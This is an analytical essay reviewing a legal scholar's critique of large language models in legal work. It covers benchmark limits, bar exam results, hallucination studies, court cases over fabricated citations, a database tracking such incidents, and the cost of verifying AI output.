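Developers often support claims about a model by citing its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Mik gives several reasons for distrusting these scores. A model may exploit accidental patterns in the questions without having the skill they are meant to test. The questions may also have been in its training data, a problem known as contamination, which she compares to showing students the exam in advance. The tasks are also narrow. LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, had 162 tasks when she wrote, one of which is to decide whether a clause requires the parties to label confidential information expressly.

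Mik objects more to the number of tasks than to the narrowness of each one. She takes the number as a sign of how hard it is to list the skills that make up legal reasoning. It is unclear what benchmark could satisfy her, because a shorter list of tasks would leave out more of those skills.

The bar exam, which US lawyers take to qualify, is harder for Mik to dismiss because it is a test for people. Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed, and *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) repeats their finding that it outperformed 90% of human test-takers. Mik objects that GPT-4 passed only once and that nobody had replicated the result. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data or said whether it had checked for leaked bar questions. She also points out that GPT-4 answered multiple-choice questions about contract law but did not have to draft or interpret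 a contract. Still, she calls the result impressive because parts of the exam required written memos. She refers readers to Eric Martínez's *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2023) for a fuller critique. Any percentile depends on which candidates the model is compared with.

Magesh and colleagues provide better evidence for Mik's doubts than she had at the time. They removed the answer choices from 20 practice bar questions and graded everything the tools wrote, including the reasoning, which clients rely on but multiple-choice tests don't grade. A later version of GPT-4 hallucinated on nine of the 20 questions, and Lexis+ AI on six.

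Newer models have taken written exams, with similar reservations. In *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues reported that AI had earned A+ grades on law school exams. But according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine in an administrative law exam, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, took the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement tribunal, which includes writing a judgment. The paper lists hallucinations, wrong citations and weak argument among their limitations. It also advises against using models to grade such answers, which makes it hard to save the expert time that Mik says evaluation requires.

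### Comparisons with lawyers

Mik thinks that comparing a model's answers with those of human lawyers is of limited use, because each lawyer may answer differently. But an error rate is hard to interpret without a human score. The company Vals AI tested research tools in July 2025 and published the results that October. According to LLRX, the specialised legal tools were right 78% to 81% of the time, ChatGPT with web search 80%, and the lawyers 69%. An error rate of about one in five looks less disqualifying when the lawyers erred in nearly one answer out of three. Some of the errors on both sides may have been defensible answers that differed from the answer key. The test did not include the Westlaw or Lexis tools, and accuracy fell by 14 points on surveys covering many states.

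Controlled trials measure how people perform when they use the tools. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned 127 law students to work with Vincent AI, a legal RAG tool, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. According to LLRX's summary, both tools made the students much more productive. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those working without AI. Those using o1-preview, which had no database to search, produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. A tool can therefore improve legal analysis while making its details less accurate, which a single score would hide.

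*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A court gives a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. In this trial, people with an AI assistant reviewed debt collection cases both faster and more accurately, possibly the first time a study has shown both gains on a legal task. The paper also summarises earlier trials with weaker results. Access to GPT-4 saved 59 law students a lot of time on drafting assignments but hardly changed the quality of their work. In a trial with 206 students reading legal complaints, AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

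These studies meet several of Mik's objections. The evidence no longer depends on one exam that one model passed once, and the trials use whole assignments that resemble legal work. Contamination matters less when researchers write new questions, as Magesh and colleagues did for most of theirs. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

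Her objection about open questions still stands, partly because researchers prefer questions they can grade. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compares models with a recently qualified lawyer on consumer law, a field chosen because its principles are well established. That makes the grading more objective, but people often consult a lawyer because the answer is not settled.

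Most of the tests also use US law. An exception is *Place Matters* (2025), in which Damian Curran and colleagues gave three models from 2024 the same legal scenarios set in different locations. LLRX reports the hallucination rates as 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. An error rate measured on US law may therefore not apply in Hong Kong, where Mik teaches.

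## Fabricated citations in court, misplaced trust, and Mik's advice to lawyers

Accuracy tests measure how often a tool makes mistakes, not whether its users notice them. Mik argues that users often miss these mistakes because the text reads so well. Courts have dealt with the consequences since 2023, and she draws on two decisions, one from New York and one from London.

### *Mata v Avianca* and *Ayinde v Haringey*

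In June 2023 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, fined two lawyers and their firm for relying on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. They represented a man suing the airline Avianca. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents, lists ten fabricated authorities in the case. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The firm said it had made a "good faith mistake" in failing to understand ChatGPT, according to Hughes (2026) in *Barristers and AI*. But the lawyers had stood by the decisions after the court questioned whether the decisions existed.

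Mik thinks the two lawyers really did not know what a language model was and treated ChatGPT as a database or search engine. Such ignorance was plausible in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release.

The High Court in London gave the second decision on 6 June 2025, ruling on two referrals together (Smith, 2025, *Generative AI and the courts*). In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a trainee barrister had cited a nonexistent case under the number of a real, unrelated one. In the joined case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a solicitor had relied on a list of 45 cases from his client. According to the University of Salford, 18 were fictitious and many others irrelevant. A lawyer's duty to check therefore extends to research that somebody else did.

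The court said that placing false material before it, intending the material to be treated as genuine, "may, depending on the person's state of knowledge, amount to a contempt". In its announcement of Mik's March 2026 seminar, the Chinese University of Hong Kong quotes this passage and says the court had lost patience with "technically uninformed counsel". It adds that by 2026 nobody can pretend not to know that LLM output must be verified meticulously.

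The passage about contempt is narrower than Mik's warning. Contempt depends on intention and knowledge, so a lawyer who honestly believes an invented case is real may not be in contempt, however careless the mistake. Ignorance is a much weaker defence to a charge of professional misconduct, because lawyers have to check their authorities whatever tool they used to find them. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings.

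Mik's advice is for lawyers, and she says less about judges. In *Caveat Lector* she quotes US Chief Justice John Roberts, who contrasted judging with calling lines in tennis. A machine can tell whether a serve was in, but legal decisions often involve grey areas that call for human judgment. Judges need to check citations just as lawyers do. Charlotin lists an order in a Georgia murder case, which the state's supreme court vacated in May 2026 because of fabricated and misrepresented cases, and a Quebec arbitration award, which a court annulled because the award relied on nonexistent authorities.

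### What a count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches in Paris, began the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. By December 2025 it held an estimated 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

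The database mainly covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It omits fakes that nobody noticed or that the other side spotted but no judge wrote about, so the total is closer to a minimum than to an estimate, although Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. Nobody can calculate an error rate from it, because the number of filings prepared with AI is unknown. Comparisons between countries are also unreliable, since US court records are easier to search than most.

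The number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The announcement of Mik's seminar said that cases were on the rise, which was true of the previous year. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the fall, and he told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Some of the fall may be temporary, because cases can take time to reach the database. Judges may also have become less inclined to write about fake citations as the novelty wore off.

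A falling count of invented cases could also hide other kinds of error. Lee sorts legal hallucinations into eight types in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*. A case with invented parties and an invented citation is often the easiest to spot, because a search finds nothing. A real case with a distorted holding is harder, so courts probably catch a smaller share of these.

Matthew Lee, the London barrister who wrote that article, also keeps a tracker of British incidents. It reached 100 entries in October 2026, including suspected and disputed ones. Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally places 64% of the entries in a category made up mostly of people without a lawyer, and 18% in one for lawyers and law-firm teams. He warns that these shares do not show which group makes more mistakes. Judges may also be more suspicious of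 one group's filings than the other's.

Experienced lawyers still make these mistakes. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report from November 2026 that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search, so a lawyer may now come across a hallucinated case without opening a chatbot. People caught with hallucinations in their filings were most often using chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). But Charlotin's database also names tools sold to lawyers. Its entries for two days in late April 2026 include two cases involving LexisNexis products and a third involving CoCounsel.

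### Why readers stop checking

Mik uses "overreliance" to mean trusting output without checking it as much as it needs. In her account, fluent and confident text discourages people from checking it, and models write true and false sentences in the same confident tone. People without legal training are most at risk, because they notice the fewest errors and may not realise that their question was difficult. Experts can also miss one false statement among many true ones, or begin to doubt their own knowledge. Mik also suggests that people may trust a chatbot on a reputable law firm's website more than one from Microsoft, even if both run on the same model.

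Mik concludes that accuracy alone is a poor guide to safety. People may distrust a system that is right 90% of the time if its errors are obvious, but trust one that is right 80% of the time if its errors are hard to see. The number of harmful errors depends on both the error rate and the share of errors that readers miss. If the first system makes ten errors in a hundred statements and the reader catches nine, one gets through; if the second makes twenty and the reader catches five, fifteen get through. She expects better models' errors to be harder to detect, but this would cancel the gain in accuracy only if the share that readers miss grew as fast as the error rate fell.

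Her main evidence comes from programming. Samia Kabir and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to software questions with answers from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of those preferences were for wrong answers. They usually recognised only obvious errors, and two of the twelve preferred an answer despite an obvious error. In interviews, participants mentioned the answers' polite language, textbook style and thoroughness.

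Mik writes that people "often preferred" ChatGPT's mostly incorrect responses. Together, the two percentages mean that participants chose a wrong ChatGPT answer in about 27% of comparisons. In nearly two-thirds of comparisons, they did not prefer ChatGPT's answer. The 77% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the ChatGPT answers they saw were wrong. If about 77% were wrong, participants favored neither correct nor incorrect ChatGPT answers. The study does show that competent people can prefer a wrong answer, which is enough to support Mik's warning.

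In a study closer to legal work, Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, trained law students to use generative AI responsibly and verify its output, then let them use it for an assignment on self-driving vehicles. He describes the results in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Of the 72 students in the course, 28 agreed to let him study their work. Few of them cited invented sources, but they more often cited real sources for claims that were not in them. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove nine out of ten cars in urban areas. In the source, that figure applied to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

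Alimardani suggests that one possible cause is "verification drift", in which people start out cautious and gradually come to trust the polished text. The finished assignments cannot show whether he is right, because they do not record what the students were thinking as they worked. Some may have run out of time. The study also did not compare these students with students working without AI, who misreport sources too.

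If Alimardani is right, users' ignorance, which Mik emphasizes, is only part of the problem. She writes that most users do not fully appreciate the risk, but his students had been taught about it. Lee gives a more striking example from the American case *Kohls v Ellison*, where an expert on AI and misinformation used GPT-4o to help draft a court statement and did not notice that the statement cited two academic articles that did not exist.

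### False premises and access to justice

Some commentators hope that LLMs will give legal help to the many people who cannot afford a lawyer. Mik calls this idea "inherently flawed", because the people who could benefit most are also the ones most at risk. They may not know which facts matter or which question to ask, and they cannot judge the answers well enough to improve their prompts. For example, a user might ask how offer and acceptance, which are contract law concepts, work in criminal law. Mik expects the model to write a plausible explanation without correcting the mistake.

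GPT-4 usually avoided this mistake in the test by Magesh and colleagues, and current models are far more capable, but many of the test's premises were absurd. Real clients tend to make believable mistakes, which models are still likely to accept, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. Missing facts are another problem that better legal knowledge alone cannot solve. A tenant who asks about an eviction may not mention a later agreement with the landlord, and a model that doesn't ask about one may give advice that is legally correct but based on incomplete facts.

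Courts are often lenient with people who represent themselves, but citation errors can still hurt their cases. In Charlotin's list for late April 2026, most of these litigants received only a warning. But an Iowa appeals court treated one person's arguments as abandoned because they lacked valid authority, and a Canadian tribunal ignored another's argument.

Mik's objection would be stronger if these people could choose between a chatbot and a lawyer, but as Hicks points out, they often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. AI should then be compared with a web search, a friend's advice or giving up. England's Court of Appeal recognised this when a mother representing herself cited false authorities after using AI. According to The Law Society's *AI in court cases and court cases about AI*, the court found her use of AI "entirely understandable" but reminded everyone that citations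 must be genuine and support the point made. Court decisions are not enough to judge whether AI helps such people overall, because people who get sound advice and settle their disputes don't appear in databases of hallucinations.

### Mik's advice and the cost of checking

Mik advises lawyers to verify every sentence and to use LLMs only "with extreme caution" and a full understanding of their limitations. She considers ChatGPT's on-screen notice that it can make mistakes an inadequate warning, because most people will ignore it. She also acknowledges that having to spend significant resources on checking each answer largely defeats the purpose of using the tool.

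A lawyer saves time with AI only if prompting and checking take less time than doing the work by hand. Alimardani spent several hours comparing every claim in each student assignment with its source, and he had missed plausible errors on his first reading. He concludes that for certain tasks, using AI and then checking everything may take longer than ordinary research. A practising lawyer would often need less time, because they may already know the main cases and would have had to read any new ones anyway. Checking adds the most time when the text covers an unfamiliar field or cites far more sources than the argument needs.

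Controlled trials have found time savings, but in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, the students using o1-preview would have saved less time if they had checked their work thoroughly enough to remove the hallucinations.

A search of court records quickly reveals whether a case exists, and Hicks describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new US court rule that requires filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. Deciding whether a case supports an argument takes longer, because someone has to read the case. Lawyers with limited time would do better to spend most of it checking citations, quotations and statements of law than to treat every sentence alike, as Mik's rule suggests.

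Checking each sentence, as her rule requires, can establish that the text is true, but it will not reveal a defence or recent judgment that the model omitted. To find those, a lawyer has to think about the problem independently of the generated text.

### Responses and adoption in 2026

Law360's *Lawyers Need To Better Understand Perils Of AI, Paper Argues* responds to Mik by name, but mainly reports her argument and interviews her without raising objections. She told Law360 the worst outcome would be for disadvantaged people or junior professionals to rely on LLMs for information in fields such as law and medicine. Magesh and colleagues also cite her, but their study is not a reply to her.

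Mik criticises David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel, whose article *Generative Interpretation* (2024) proposes using LLMs to help interpret contracts. She objects in a footnote that they seem to assume LLMs understand language. This doesn't fully answer their proposal, because courts often ask what words ordinarily mean, and a model trained on a vast amount of ordinary usage might provide good evidence of that even if it understands nothing. A study by Noam Kolt, which Mik cites elsewhere in the paper, gives her a better argument. Kolt found that GPT-3's answers about consumer contracts changed with the wording of the question but hardly at all with the wording of the contract. A tool that behaved like this would be useless for interpretation, though GPT-3 is several generations old.

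In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) does not cite Mik but shares her concerns about hallucination and overreliance. Gultekin-Várkonyi goes further, suggesting that lawyers should not use these tools until both problems are completely solved, and considers that impossible. In one of the article's examples, a Turkish enforcement office preferred ChatGPT's rent calculation to undisputed documents. But a standard of no errors would rule out human lawyers too. A less drastic remedy may be to make answers easier to check, since the article also cites research by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations that do this can reduce overreliance. A tool that links each statement to the relevant passage may therefore do more good than another warning.

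Alan Ma of Birmingham City University worries about the opposite mistake in *AI: Not all bad?* (2025), which draws on seven cases from England, Wales and Ireland. He argues that some judges have begun to discount material because they think AI produced it, without evidence that anything is wrong with it. *AI in the dock*, a summary in New Law Journal, says that this is unfair to honest users, especially people without a lawyer, and that Ma wants judges and regulators to learn more about AI and adopt verification procedures. Mik's reasoning supports Ma on this point. If true and false output look alike, a judge cannot find the false statements by looking for a ChatGPT style and has to check the authorities.

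Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in a February 2026 speech, which Lee quotes, that hallucinations would "very likely soon be things of the past". Lee had once expected the same, but wrote in October that he "was proved wrong". Charlotin's figures have fallen since the start of 2026, which gives Vos's prediction some support, but they still include several hundred cases a quarter.

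Most legal professionals use general-purpose AI at work, according to a 2026 industry report that Hicks cites. Law360's *How UK Lawyers Are Responding to AI* reports that UK lawyers are split on the role of AI, and that those at larger firms and at firms that provide training are more enthusiastic. In a US survey that Hicks also cites, 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms during the summer, said they had used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. They are among the junior users Mik worries about most, so her advice depends heavily on more experienced lawyers checking their work.
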